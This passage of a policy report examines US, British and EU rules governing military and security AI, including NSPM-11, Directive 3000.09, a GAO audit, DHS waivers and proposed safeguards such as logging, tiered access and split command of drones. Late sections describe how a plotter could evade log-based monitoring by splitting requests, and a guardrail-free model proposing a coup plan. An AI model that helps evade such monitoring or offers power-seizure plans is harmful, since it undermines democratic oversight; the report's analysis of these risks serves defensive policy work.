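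The punishment was modest. Prosecutors won 11 convictions, but appeal courts overturned those of North and Poindexter, and President George H. W. Bush pardoned six other people in 1992. Congress closed some of the gaps with a 1991 law that required written findings, banned retroactive ones and covered every part of the government, including the council's staff, but it kept the phrase "in a timely fashion".

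That statute also excludes "traditional military activities". In 2018 Congress put secret military cyber operations in this category, so the Pentagon does not need a presidential finding for them, but it must notify the armed services committees within 48 hours after a sensitive operation. Congress chose this lighter procedure itself, whereas the route it closed for the council's staff had involved evading a rule.

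### Weapons that most of Congress cannot see

Before anyone uses a new weapon, the Pentagon may hide its existence in a Special Access Program. Officials must approve each person's access individually, even for people with a top-secret clearance, and can publicly deny that the programme exists. The F-117 stealth aircraft, for example, became operational in 1983, but the Pentagon did not acknowledge it until 1988.

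The Defense Department must normally report these programmes to congressional committees. For a "waived" programme, the defence secretary can leave information out of the reports and share it only with each relevant committee's chair, senior opposition member, staff director and security manager. The other members may vote on the defence budget without knowing the programme is in it.

Patell and Guest think weapons derived from powerful AI, including those that AI research agents helped design, might end up in this category. The category exists for the department's most sensitive advanced technology, so a design that gives a large military advantage would be an obvious candidate. They suggest barring waived status for AI-derived programmes. The programmes would stay secret from the public, but more legislators would know what the executive had built and could question it.

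The secrecy weakens oversight even if nobody intends misuse. Limiting a design to a small compartment keeps it from foreign spies, but it also hides it from colleagues who might have asked what it was for. If a president then used the weapon in a covert action and limited notice to the Gang of Eight, only a small group in Congress would know about either the weapon or the operation, and they could not openly ask their colleagues for help in stopping it.

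### How long the rules lasted

Obama's strike guidance lasted a little over four years, and Biden's memorandum lasted 27 months. PPD-20 lasted almost six years, including the first 19 months under Trump, who disliked it. While these rules were in force, officials prepared the files, held the meetings and sometimes lost the argument, so the rules did shape ordinary work. They constrained the next president much less, because he could replace them with a signature and keep the replacement secret for months or years. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI just as easily, on his first day back in office.

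The covert action statute has lasted since 1991 because a president cannot repeal it without Congress. Presidents have also had less reason to seek repeal, since the statute's exceptions let them delay notifying Congress or notify only eight of its members.

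## Which procedures govern military and security AI today, and are they followed?

Congress wrote the rules on covert action into law, but most American rules on military and intelligence AI are memoranda and directives that a president or department head can replace. President Trump replaced the main one in June 2026.

That memorandum, NSM-25, dated from October 2024, when Joe Biden was president. Its companion framework banned national security agencies from certain uses of AI, including tracking people solely because they had exercised constitutional rights such as free speech, and inferring someone's religion or politics from biometric data alone. They also could not remove humans from the steps by which a president starts or ends the use of nuclear weapons.

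The framework allowed other risky uses under certain conditions. A use counted as "high-impact" if the AI's output was a principal basis for a decision that could seriously harm national security or people's rights or safety, such as labelling someone a suspected terrorist. For each high-impact use, the agency had to assess the risks, test the system, train its operators and keep monitoring it. It also had to list these uses every year. An agency's chief AI officer could not waive the bans, but could waive these conditions in writing if, for instance, they would create an unacceptable obstacle to critical operations.

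A lawyer who objected to finding the forty politicians could have cited the ban on tracking people for exercising their rights, which fits the ministry official's plan almost exactly. But no one outside the agency had to approve the search. Much of the paperwork was secret, so the public has little evidence of how well agencies followed the framework in its 19 months.

### What NSPM-11 requires

The White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which Trump signed on 5 June, rescinded NSM-25 and its associated guidance. It blames earlier administrations for slowing the adoption of AI with "undue bureaucracy". Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) describes the change as a shift from putting cautious governance first to putting speed first. The new policy has four pillars:

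- **Adoption:** Agencies must remove unnecessary barriers and give national security staff broad access to the most advanced models without delay.
- **Adaptation:** They should draw on commercial and open-source AI from many suppliers, and may customise it or build their own where commercial products don't fit.
- **Assurance:** Systems must be reliable, robust, steerable and controllable, and no supplier may be able to disable them.
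- **Accountability:** Agencies must not use AI to censor free speech, embed ideological bias or conduct "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance activities", and commanders and agency heads answer for compliance.

NSPM-11's adaptation pillar would let an agency make a model without guardrails, as long as the result was lawful and controllable. The memorandum does not state who may use such a model or who must approve it first.

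The ban covers any surveillance that is unauthorised or unlawful. It is a little broader than existing law, because an officer who runs a lawful search without the required permission also violates the ban. But the memorandum does not specify whose authorisation counts. An administration with a president's signature and a favourable legal opinion, like those behind the warrantless interception of 2001, could claim that it was obeying NSPM-11.

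The administration presents the ban as a firm commitment, and its fact sheet, quoted by MeriTalk, calls civil liberties and constitutional protections "non-negotiable". EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) says the memorandum only pays lip service to them. EPIC has the better case on procedure, because the Constitution and privacy laws already bound these agencies and the memorandum does not require an approver or an audit log for any particular use. NSM-25's bans also overlapped with existing law, but they named specific acts, which made forbidden orders easier for subordinates to recognise.

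NSPM-11 relies mainly on the chain of command, which it defines as the designated line of people who exercise authority "to accomplish a lawful objective". Commanders, directors and agency heads are responsible for compliance at every level. This could work well against a captain who uses AI to look up a former partner, because the captain's superiors have reason to stop it and could get in trouble if they don't. It works badly when the order to misuse AI comes from the top, because the person responsible for compliance is then breaking the rules. The memorandum also creates no right that citizens can enforce in court. In the Council on Foreign Relations' *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*, two experts look to Congress to set the limits.

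### Three documents due in September

The memorandum left much of the detail to three documents due within 90 days, by 3 September 2026:

- an update to Defense Department Directive 3000.09, the policy on autonomous weapons
- a policy for governing AI in national security systems, including reporting requirements
- a classified annex on sensitive national security issues

However, NSM-25 lapsed immediately, so agencies had only their own policies and existing law to follow, at least until the replacement policy was written.

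The Pentagon does not appear to have published a revised Directive 3000.09 by early December. It is unclear whether officials have finished the governance policy, which is supposed to stay close to the rules for civilian agencies where appropriate. NSPM-11 does not require anyone to publish either document, and the annex would be secret.

Senator Gallego, a Democrat, had warned Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth in June about the risks of rewriting the directive quickly (Gallego, 2026). He asked what would protect soldiers and allies if the new version shortened testing or limited commanders' and operators' ability to exercise judgement. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy* notes that NSPM-11 now requires a review of the directive every year, the first time it has had a fixed review cycle. Annual reviews could help the directive keep up with the technology, but they also give each defense secretary a regular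 opportunity to loosen the rules.

Plans for the weapons themselves have moved faster. A memo of 30 November sets out how the Pentagon will create an Autonomous Warfare Command to bring its scattered drone programmes under one four-star headquarters (Vincent, 2026, *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*). The Pentagon aims to send the president its choice of commander by 7 January and have the command ready to begin operating by October 2027. According to the memo, the defense secretary can delegate the powers already available if Congress does not pass the necessary legislation in time.

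### One drone through the senior review

Until a replacement appears, the 2023 version of Directive 3000.09 is the best public guide to the rules for autonomous weapons. Ashton Carter, then deputy defense secretary, issued the first version in 2012, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Defense Primer*. The directive defines an autonomous weapon as one that, once activated, can select and attack targets without further action by an operator. It requires that the weapon's design allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...", which does not mean that a person has to approve each attack.

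Suppose the army wants a drone that circles over a battlefield, recognises armoured vehicles and attacks them without asking anyone. The drone would go through these steps:

1. Army officials work through a full-page flowchart of go/no-go decisions, which Breaking Defense describes as one of the useful additions in 2023. Because the drone picks its own targets and is not a purely defensive system, it needs a senior review. A Pentagon working group on autonomous weapons helps them prepare.
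2. Before formal development begins, three people must approve the project: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. They check that the drone will stay within the area and time that a commander sets, and that it will otherwise stop or ask an operator. They also need a preliminary legal review and a plan for testing.
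3. The army builds the drone and tests it under realistic conditions, including against an enemy trying to confuse it.
4. Before soldiers can use it, a second senior review checks the test results, the controls, the training and the law. The under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replaces the research under secretary on the panel.
5. In combat, commanders and operators must still follow the law of war, safety rules and the rules of engagement, as Garamone (2023), in *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive*, reports.

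This review is a real obstacle because three senior officials must agree twice, with a legal review each time. But all three owe their posts to the president, and the deputy defense secretary can waive the senior review, though not the legal one, when there is an urgent military need. Outsiders also cannot easily check how the review works in practice. In 2023 the Pentagon said it could not discuss the process for any particular weapon, according to DefenseScoop's *After 3000.09 update, DOD stays quiet on lethal autonomous weapon reviews* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) accepted that the directive showed the department was serious about having a process, but called the directive an inadequate response to the legal and ethical risks.

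Some weapons are exempt from the senior review, including drones that attack only targets an operator has chosen and human-supervised guns that defend a crewed ship against incoming missiles. The directive does not cover cyber tools, unarmed drones or systems that are not weapons.

General-purpose AI models fall into this last group. A model that searches phone records and drafts a list of houses to raid is not a weapon, even if soldiers act on the list within the hour. *Defining Autonomy* argues that the connected software that helps find, choose and attack a target should itself count as a weapon system. This would close part of the gap but make it hard to decide which mapping tools and databases belong to the weapon. Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions.

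Neither change would help much against the ministry official, because the senior review assesses a machine's design and whether it will work as intended, not who will use it or what targets they will choose. A drone that passed both reviews could still be deployed outside a parliament. Other laws restrict the use of American troops at home, but the senior review wouldn't alert anyone to that use.

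### From starting an attack to watching one

In January 2026 Hegseth issued an AI strategy that directed the Pentagon to become an "AI-first" force. The strategy also changed what the department means by "Responsible AI", according to *Artificial Intelligence*, an October 2026 report by the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress. The term had referred to ways of making AI safe and trustworthy, but it now also involves using models without supplier policies that might limit lawful military applications. Arms Control Today's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* reports that Hegseth told the department on 9 January to require suppliers to accept "any lawful use" of their models.

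A government can reasonably argue for lifting suppliers' limits, because voters can remove a president but have no say in a company's usage policy. But without those limits, preventing misuse depends more on the government's own rules, and the strategy did not add approvers or logs to compensate. What counts as "lawful" also depends on who interprets the law. The Pentagon's own lawyers would usually interpret it first, and the administration had dismissed the top lawyers of the army, navy and air force the year before.

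Hegseth has openly accepted more risk for speed. In a January speech, he called staffing and committee cycles that take months and years unacceptable, and said that moving too slowly was a bigger danger than "imperfect alignment". He has since told commanders to weigh delay as a risk for counter-drone equipment, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*.

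In April 2026, the Pentagon also revised its doctrine on choosing targets, without announcing the change. The document is unclassified, but the latest public version dates from 2018. Bloomberg obtained the new version, and The Straits Times published Bloomberg's account as *Pentagon sees broader role for AI in setting military targets*. A new chapter on the future describes a move from systems in which "a human initiates actions" to ones "where AI initiates actions with human monitoring". The chapter also says that the speed of future wars may require completely autonomous systems.

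This would reverse the default. Hesitation delays an attack that a human has to start, but an attack started by AI goes ahead unless the person monitoring it steps in quickly enough. The soldiers in Seoul who stalled in a convenience store would not have delayed an operation run this way.

The chapter describes a possible future and does not authorise anyone to field such systems. The doctrine also warns against relying on AI without human oversight, holds commanders responsible for what they attack, and calls for "unambiguous ethical guidelines" but does not provide them. According to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Pentagon official told Bloomberg that a human is always in the loop for critical decisions and that the department's AI does not select or strike targets by itself. This is compatible with the chapter because the official was describing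 current systems. But the present safeguard therefore rests partly on practice, which could change before the public saw any new rule.

The Pentagon can write stricter procedures for AI. MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development* describes an instruction that took effect on 8 September 2026. Programmers must treat AI-written code as unverified, and a human must approve any AI-generated change to functions that affect security or safety. Teams must record which models and versions they used, and designated officials must be able to audit the use of approved AI services. These requirements protect the department from bad code, but similar ones could apply to a search for forty home addresses.

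### What the auditors found

The GAO report provides the best evidence on whether the Pentagon follows its AI rules. It examined six "tenets" of Responsible AI, covering matters such as oversight, testing and monitoring, that the deputy defense secretary set out in a 2021 memo. A 2022 plan divided the work of applying them into 64 tasks.

GAO auditors surveyed ten parts of the Pentagon and asked each about one AI project. Bot Mutiny's *Pentagon Responsible AI* (2026) lists them as the army, navy, air force, Space Force, Marine Corps, Special Operations Command, Cyber Command and three defence agencies. The projects included systems that recognise targets automatically and AI agents that carry out tasks. The survey ran from 12 June to 14 August 2025, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Finds Uneven Oversight Across 10 Pentagon AI Use Cases* (2026), and GAO updated its project summaries until March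 2026.

| What GAO asked or checked | Result |
|---|---|
| Do the project's requirements align with the tenets? | Four of ten said none did |
| Will someone continuously monitor the AI's output after deployment? | Seven said yes, three didn't know |
| Has the team identified risks in operational use? | Six said yes, four said no |
| Does guidance set up an oversight body, or begin to? | Nine of ten |
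| Does guidance set up oversight activities, or begin to? | Seven of ten |
| Posts filled in the Responsible AI Division, February 2026 | Three of ten |
| Unfinished tasks in the 2022 plan, April 2026 | 29 of 64 |

The results show that it is easier to set up an oversight body than to make sure oversight happens. Nine components had at least begun to set up a body, but three could not say whether anyone would monitor the AI they were building, so they had probably not planned for monitoring.

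These figures do not measure how common the problems are. The Pentagon had reported 378 AI projects by February 2026, and officials thought the true number was higher. GAO did not choose its ten cases to represent the rest, and even in a random sample, four out of ten would be consistent with a true share anywhere from about 12% to 74%. The answers also came from the officials themselves, and some projects were early enough that a team might reasonably not have settled its monitoring plans. But officials who know that Congress will read their answers have little reason to make their projects look worse than they are.

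The survey also predates the January strategy and NSPM-11, so it describes how officials treated the older, more cautious policy. Compliance could have improved or worsened since. The tenets were never binding in the way a directive is. Alissa Czyz, who led the review, described them as "a memo" that the department had signalled people should follow, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026).

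The staffing figures are more reliable because they cover a whole office rather than a sample. The department authorised ten Responsible AI posts in 2023, including one for an ethicist, and officials told GAO they were unlikely to fill the vacant ones during a reorganisation. That reorganisation moved the Pentagon's chief AI office down a level in August 2025, from reporting directly to the deputy defense secretary to sitting under the under secretary for research and engineering, whose job is to develop new technology.

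A council that coordinates this work also stopped meeting from late 2024 until August 2025. Its staff blamed other priorities, including writing guidance on generative AI, according to Military Times' *Pentagon AI oversight office struggles to keep pace with department’s ambitions* (2026). Four components told the auditors that during the gap they had run into problems the council could have helped with. The council had no charter saying how often it should meet, so it could stop meeting without being abolished.

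Some obstacles were technical. The Marine Corps reported that the Responsible AI tools did not work on classified networks, where some of the most sensitive projects are. The Air Force said it could not see enough of the data or design behind its suppliers' models to assess them. The Pentagon agreed to give the council a charter and deal with the staff shortage but had done neither by 22 October, according to GAO.

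Three senior Democratic senators wrote to defence officials on 21 September that "recent events" had made them worry that adopting AI was taking priority over governing it. They feared that this might have led to faulty AI-assisted operations (Briseño, 2026, *Senators Seek Probe Of AI Errors In Military Operations*). The letter does not establish that AI caused any particular mistake.

Congress has begun to write some requirements into law. The 2026 defense act orders the Pentagon to develop a standard way of assessing the AI models it uses, according to the Institute for Law & AI, and drafts of the 2027 act deal with autonomous weapons. A bipartisan Senate bill would go further on commercial models. It would make the defense secretary set reporting requirements for large AI contractors, though its guidance for them would be voluntary (Vincent, 2026, *Bipartisan Senate bill would push DOD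 to expand its oversight*).

### Homeland Security's waiver

Civilian agencies follow a different memorandum, M-25-21, which the White House's Office of Management and Budget (OMB) issued in April 2025. Like NSM-25, it sets conditions for high-impact AI, meaning systems whose output is a principal basis for decisions with significant effects on people's rights or safety. Agencies must test such a system, assess its likely effects, monitor it, train its operators and keep humans accountable for it. Where appropriate, they must also give people a way to appeal, and they must stop using any system that doesn't meet the conditions.

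M-25-21 excludes national security systems, such as those that support intelligence work or the command of troops, but it applies to much of the Department of Homeland Security (DHS). DHS includes Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), the agency that arrests and deports immigrants. These rules may matter more than the Pentagon's when the government uses AI to coerce people inside the United States.

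A new version of DHS's own AI directive also took effect in September 2026. According to FedScoop's *What’s new in Homeland Security’s updated AI policy*, the directive still bans improper "systemic or large-scale monitoring, surveillance, or tracking of individuals". It also bans predictions of people's emotional state or future behaviour. But the department's chief AI officer can waive any requirement in the directive, including these bans.

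Tom Bowman of the Center for Democracy & Technology, a digital rights group, told FedScoop that "a rule that comes with its own off switch is not a rule." He objects that the officer can grant a waiver without review by the privacy or civil rights offices, without telling Congress or the public, and without setting an end date. A waiver must still be consistent with law, regulation and government-wide policy. Rachel Levinson-Waldman of the Brennan Center, a legal policy institute, thinks any competent chief AI officer could write a justification that explains away the tension.

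| Rule | What officials can waive | Who can waive it | Outside notice of the waiver |
|---|---|---|---|
| NSM-25 framework (rescinded) | Conditions for high-impact uses, but not the bans | Agency's chief AI officer | Within the executive branch |
| Directive 3000.09 | Senior review, but not the legal review | Deputy defense secretary | None required in public |
| M-25-21 | Conditions for high-impact uses | Agency's chief AI officer | Report to OMB and a public summary |
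| DHS directive | Any requirement, including bans | DHS chief AI officer | None to Congress or the public, according to Bowman |

The reference to government-wide policy should keep M-25-21's conditions in force for high-impact systems, including its requirement to report waivers. But M-25-21 regulates risky uses without banning large-scale monitoring, so it does not replace DHS's own ban when DHS waives it.

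The question could soon have practical consequences. In September ICE awarded Thomson Reuters Special Services a $125 million contract for services that would let the agency monitor a million people and spot possible crime or fraud before it happens. An ICE spokesperson told FedScoop that the agency's use of AI is subject to governance and reporting requirements, and that ICE's technology office will assess whether any AI the contractor uses complies with the directive. But that office is part of the agency that wants the service. The ban covers only "improper" monitoring, so ICE might also conclude that it doesn't need a waiver.

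The department could make a stronger case for waivers in general by arguing that nobody can foresee every emergency. After a kidnapping or an earthquake, for example, officials might have good reason to track large numbers of phones. This would justify a short exception for a particular operation, but not letting one official suspend any ban without a time limit.

A less conspicuous change is that the chief privacy officer, who once had to ensure that AI "does not erode" privacy protections, now has to ensure only that it "complies" with them. The directive also tells staff to share AI models across the department and the wider government. Bowman welcomes the possible gain in transparency but worries that one office will reuse a model for a purpose that nobody reviewed. For example, a model that DHS approved for finding missing children could be useful for finding protesters.

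### Britain and the European Union

The British Ministry of Defence published *Dependable Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (JSP 936) in November 2024. It turns five ethical principles the ministry adopted in 2022 into requirements for staff. Each major part of the ministry must have a senior officer responsible for AI, and project teams must assess ethical and legal risks throughout a system's life and refer the more serious ones upwards. The rules apply to AI across defence, including weapons, planning tools and office software. They would therefore require a risk assessment for a general-purpose model that the US Directive 3000.09 does not cover.

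The British process is broader and its text is public, but it is no more independent. The ministry wrote the rules, appoints the responsible officers and can revise the document without a vote in Parliament. Like the Pentagon's senior review, the process mainly covers projects. Once a planning model has passed review, JSP 936 does not require a second person to approve each query an official makes about a named citizen.

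The closest thing to such a requirement applies to police. The European Union's AI Act lets them use live facial recognition in public places only for a short list of purposes, such as finding trafficking victims, stopping an imminent terrorist attack or locating suspects in serious crimes. A court or an independent authority must normally approve each use beforehand. In an emergency, police can start first but must apply for approval within 24 hours, and if refused, they must stop immediately and delete the data. DHS's waiver has no independent approver and no such deadline.

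The same Act exempts AI that governments use exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. A minister who wanted to use cameras to find forty politicians by morning would therefore have a strong incentive to call the search a national security operation. A court might later reject that label, but the politicians could already be in custody by then.

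## What would procedures designed against misuse contain, and what would they cost?

Most current rules provide for review of an AI system before a government begins to use it, and leave later requests to the user and the chain of command. Researchers concerned about misuse have proposed procedures that would apply once a system is in use. Many of these proposals are only a few lines long, so an agency that adopted them would still have to decide who signs off on a request, how quickly, and how to handle requests that come in the middle of the night.

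### Rules built around the model specification

Patell and Guest suggest that the government adopt policies on model specifications with four elements:

- specific guarantees written into the specification
- monitoring and auditing if anyone ever removes a guarantee
- as little access as possible to models without their guarantees
- a public process for changing the specification

The proposed guarantee is respect for other countries' sovereignty, which the United States has already promised in the UN Charter and in the Shanghai Communiqué, its 1972 joint statement with China. For domestic use, Forethought suggests that a government's AI should follow the law and serve the official purpose of the institution that uses it, rather than a party or a person. It also suggests that the AI should refuse to help anyone bypass the security of an AI project.

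Training doesn't make a model follow its specification reliably, so a written guarantee is weak protection against misuse. It is more useful as a default that somebody has to change. For example, a cyber unit that needs a model to write malicious code would have to ask for a version without the guarantee against doing so, and auditors would learn from the request which model to watch and which users to limit. The unit wouldn't need to make that request if the specification had never contained the guarantee.

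Patell and Guest leave the details of the public process open. An agency could borrow the public comment stage that American regulators use. Military secrecy makes this harder, because a new clause might reveal a new capability. To address this, Forethought proposes showing the full specification of a military system to several trusted parties and publishing a redacted version. Outsiders could then see if a clause on sovereignty had been removed, unless that part of the specification was redacted.

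To keep guardrail-free models away from most staff, Forethought suggests offering the models only through an interface that logs and monitors each use, or requiring several people's permission. A developer could also make such a model only for a particular test and delete it afterwards. One reason Forethought gives for these limits is that a leader who had never thought of seizing power might ask a guardrail-free model for advice on some other goal and receive a plan for a coup, with plausible deniability, as the best way to achieve it.

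*AI Behind Closed Doors* (Stix, Pistillo and colleagues, 2025) describes tiered access in more detail for AI companies, whose staff use new models before the public does. A few cleared employees, such as security researchers, would have full access, while sales staff might have none. Access would narrow as models became more capable. Users would need training first, their permissions would expire, and the software would lock out anyone who broke the policy. AI agents would have their own access rights, so that an employee could not use an agent to reach a model the employee was not allowed to use.

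In a defence ministry, a logistics clerk might get the standard model without access to files on citizens, and an intelligence analyst might get access to those files one approved case at a time. Permissions need expiry dates because people otherwise keep them when they change jobs. But there is little experience with this design. Stix and colleagues drew on examples from nuclear weapons, dangerous pathogens and banking, and cited evidence that AI companies in 2025 weren't monitoring their own staff's AI use.

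### Dividing command of autonomous weapons

If one general can direct a thousand armed drones, the general no longer needs soldiers' consent. Forethought describes two ways to prevent this. In the first, the army keeps its ordinary hierarchy and gives each junior officer a few drones, so a general can use the whole force only by going through those officers. In the second, the drones can act as one large group, but several people have to approve its orders. A bigger change in the group's objectives could require more approvers.

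The two designs have different weaknesses. Suppose, for example, that a plotter needs 300 of 1,000 drones. Each person has a 20% chance of refusing an abusive order and a 3% chance of reporting it to outsiders, independently of the others.

| | Small commands: 50 officers with 20 drones each | Joint approval: 5 approvers for all 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Plotter gets at least 300 drones | Almost certain | 33% |
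| At least one person reports the plot | 78% | 14% |
| One person is out of reach during an attack | 20 drones stay idle | All 1,000 stay idle |

Small commands hardly limit the plotter, who needs only 15 of the 50 officers. Even if each officer were as likely to refuse as to obey, at least 15 would obey more than 99% of the time. The main benefit of small commands is that 50 people learn of the plan. Joint approval blocks more orders, but a leader can fill five posts with loyal people more easily than 50, and one missing approver can stop the force from acting in a real war. An army could combine the two by letting each officer defend a position alone with 20 drones and requiring joint approval before many groups act together.

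Forethought also suggests letting a court veto unlawful orders. A veto works only if the judge hears of the order in time and is free to object. Yoon's list of people to locate included judges, who could not have vetoed an order if they had been detained. Requiring a judge's consent before troops or drones move against a parliament would be safer, because a plotter who arrested the judge would still lack that consent.

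Forethought also proposes a strict ban on autonomous weapons firing on a country's own citizens, though it labels this idea more speculative. The army could use the weapons abroad, but at home only against foreign invaders or hostile AI systems. If citizens rebelled, human soldiers would have to respond without them. The rule would preserve the check that worked imperfectly in Seoul, since a leader who wanted to shoot protesters would still need people willing to do it.

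The obvious way around the citizenship rule is to call the protesters foreign agents, much as the American government designated drug traffickers as terrorists before attacking their boats. Forethought warns that the rule could have dangerous edge cases and wants many independent groups to test for them before deployment. A ban based on place might be easier to check than one based on citizenship. For example, autonomous weapons inside the national territory could be allowed to fire only at missiles and uncrewed aircraft, which would also protect foreign residents. Neither ban would stop unarmed drones from following politicians home.

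Forethought would also have both the legislature and the executive oversee powerful AI-driven weapons research. Factories would face scrutiny based on what they could produce, whatever their stated purpose. For example, a plant that builds delivery drones would get closer inspection if it could quickly and quietly switch to armed ones. The army would buy from several suppliers so that no single company could sabotage or secretly control the whole force.

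### Logs that outsiders can read

One of Forethought's policy ideas is to keep comprehensive logs of the government's AI use and give them the legal status of federal records, which American agencies cannot lawfully destroy without the approval of the National Archives. That status would offer some protection against officials like Oliver North, who shredded files, although a separate law governs the records of the president's own staff and leaves the president more control over them.

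Someone also has to review the logs. Forethought would have software automatically flag suspicious activity and send it to an outside body, ideally something like the surveillance court or a congressional committee. Mieke Eoyang, a former Pentagon official for cyber policy, proposes in Defense One's *Military AI needs guardrails* that the Pentagon and AI companies decide which requests a model should block, which it should redirect, and which it should immediately report to the user's commanders. Her examples include a disgruntled soldier who asks how to evade security and sell classified data.

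Reporting to commanders works for Eoyang's soldier, whose superiors want to catch him. But if the commander is planning the abuse, the alert goes to the wrong person, so flags about the domestic use of troops or files on politicians should also go outside the ministry. The outside body would need secure computers and staff with security clearances, because foreign spies would want an archive of every plan the army has made with AI.

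Suppliers could run part of the procedure too. One draft framework for AI companies that sell to governments sets two red lines. A human must exercise real judgement over each decision to use force, and nobody may use the company's AI to profile people from bulk data unless specific facts already point to them. The company would allow uses near either line only where it could monitor them and suspend the service. It would supply only narrow models, for jobs such as translation, to machines cut off from its network.

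A seven-member body inside the company would review sensitive contracts within ten working days, a deadline that could be extended once by another ten. It could not block a contract. But if the chief executive went ahead despite a finding that the contract broke a red line, the company's AI staff would see the override counted in a yearly report. Other contracts would start at once and be reviewed within 15 working days.

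The right to suspend service under the framework conflicts with NSPM-11, in which the White House bans suppliers from being able to disable military AI. Reviews under the framework mostly cover contracts rather than single requests, and ordinary military planning falls outside both of its red lines. A plan to move soldiers into a capital would therefore probably not trigger the framework's stricter review.

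### Three thousand soldiers in the capital

Suppose a river has flooded half of a capital city. At six in the evening, a major in the defence ministry wants a general-purpose model to plan the movement of 3,000 soldiers into the city for ten days, with trucks, boats, roadblocks and guards for public buildings. A general preparing a coup would need a very similar plan. The procedure below combines the proposals described so far, but the times and the choice of approvers are invented.

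| Step | Who decides | What the log records | Ordinary route | Emergency route |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Access | A board, in advance | User, permissions, expiry date | No delay | No delay for duty officers |
| Request | The major | Purpose, area, troop numbers, end date, legal basis | 20 minutes | 5 minutes |
| Approval | Operations chief, a justice ministry lawyer and a civil emergency official, who must all agree | Each answer and the reasons, including refusals | Up to 12 hours | Any one of the three, in 10 minutes; the other two within 12 hours |
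| Planning | The major, using the standard model | Every instruction, file opened and draft | 30 minutes | 30 minutes, without files on named people |
| Outside check | A judge, if the plan covers parliament, a court, the election office or a broadcaster | The flag and the judge's answer | Up to 24 hours, for flagged parts only | The same, with a duty judge on call |
| Orders | The commander of each unit | Who gave and accepted each order | No added delay | No added delay |
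| Review | An inspector outside the ministry | Findings | Within 30 days | Within 3 days |

The ordinary route takes about 13 hours, or up to 37 if the plan includes a sensitive building. The flood is a real emergency, so the major takes the emergency route. The operations chief agrees, and the plan is ready by 18:45. The inspector gets a notice as soon as the emergency permission begins. If the lawyer and the civil emergency official haven't both signed by the next morning, the permission ends and the unit commanders have to stop or find another legal basis.

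The model's draft puts guards around the parliament building, which stands near the water. Software flags this part and holds it for the duty judge, while the boats and field kitchens go ahead. The judge can ask why the building needs soldiers when the police already guard it, much as Colonel Kim asked what the helicopters over Seoul were for. If the judge doesn't answer the phone, the soldiers stay away from parliament, and the archive in its basement may flood because nobody moved it. Any procedure that stops much abuse will probably cause some losses like this.

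Suppose the request comes from the general planning a coup. If he includes parliament in it, a lawyer and a judge learn about it before the troops move. He could leave parliament out and draw the cordon himself on a paper map, since surrounding one building doesn't require AI. He would then have used the model only to bring soldiers into the city, and the log would record a relief operation whose troops then went somewhere else. This evidence could help a prosecutor, but it would probably come too late to protect the lawmakers inside.

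The general could also split the plan into requests that each look harmless, asking for truck timetables one day and guard rotas the next. Forethought expects some misuse to be visible only across many sessions, and recommends reviewing logs for patterns, taking into account each user's role and duties. A reviewer might notice, for example, that an artillery officer has started asking about bus routes near parliament. If the standard model refuses to help, the general needs one without guardrails, which another agency holds.

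The ban on autonomous weapons would matter most at the end. The general would still need many of the 3,000 soldiers to cooperate, and they could stall, as some did in Seoul. If armed robots could replace the soldiers, the commanders' refusals recorded in the log would not slow the operation much.

### The case for speed

Opponents of such procedures can argue that a country that adopts AI slowly may lose a war and, as a result, its constitution. NSPM-11 complains of "undue bureaucracy" and argues that America's competitors kept deploying AI with little regard for human oversight or civil liberties. Forethought partly agrees, conceding that its rules may slow adoption and that protecting democracy matters only if the democracy survives foreign competition.

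The objection also becomes stronger as AI improves. If human staff need five days to write a plan and approval takes one more, approval takes up a sixth of the total time. If a model writes the plan in ten minutes, the same approval takes up more than 99%. The army still gets its plan in about one day instead of six, but in a war its speed relative to the enemy matters, and the enemy may have dropped the approval altogether.

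The best recent evidence that slow procedures can do harm comes from efforts to defend American bases against drones. In January 2026, the Pentagon's inspector general found that confused policies had left some bases in the United States unable to protect themselves adequately (DefenseScoop, 2026). The Pentagon replied that it had already consolidated its guidelines. The finding is stronger evidence against unclear rules than against strict ones, but either could delay a base commander's response to an unidentified drone.

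In September, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth signed a memo to speed up approvals for weapons and sensors that counter drones. A spokesperson for the responsible task force said it "will not accept a slow-moving bureaucracy when faced with a fast-moving threat", as Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues new directive to hasten U.S. military’s counter-drone pursuits*, reported. ExecutiveGov describes the main changes:

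- Commanders must weigh the risk of delay alongside the risk of using the equipment.
- Anyone who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to the task force.
- Every approval step needs a responsible owner, a deadline and a route for appeals to higher levels.
- Lawyers should normally finish reviewing a weapon within ten days of receiving the necessary information.
- If an approver has not answered after 30 days, the requester must tell the defense secretary's office.

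*Hegseth issues ‘corrected copy’ of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the corrected version, dated 5 November, tells officials to record any delay or denial as a "risk of inaction" and says that "self-imposed restrictions" will not delay protection against drones.

Unlike procedures against misuse, which make it harder to proceed, the memo makes it harder to refuse. This is reasonable for drone defence, because a base without a jammer is in danger and the jammer mostly threatens a machine. According to the Pentagon's press release, reprinted in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer, the memo does not change the rules on operational use or authorise violations of law.

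The same approach would be dangerous for coercive uses, because an approver who expects trouble only for refusing will usually agree. A lawyer who refused to open forty politicians' files would have to justify the refusal to the people who wanted them opened. In Seoul, Colonel Kim would have had to sign an explanation for stopping the helicopters.

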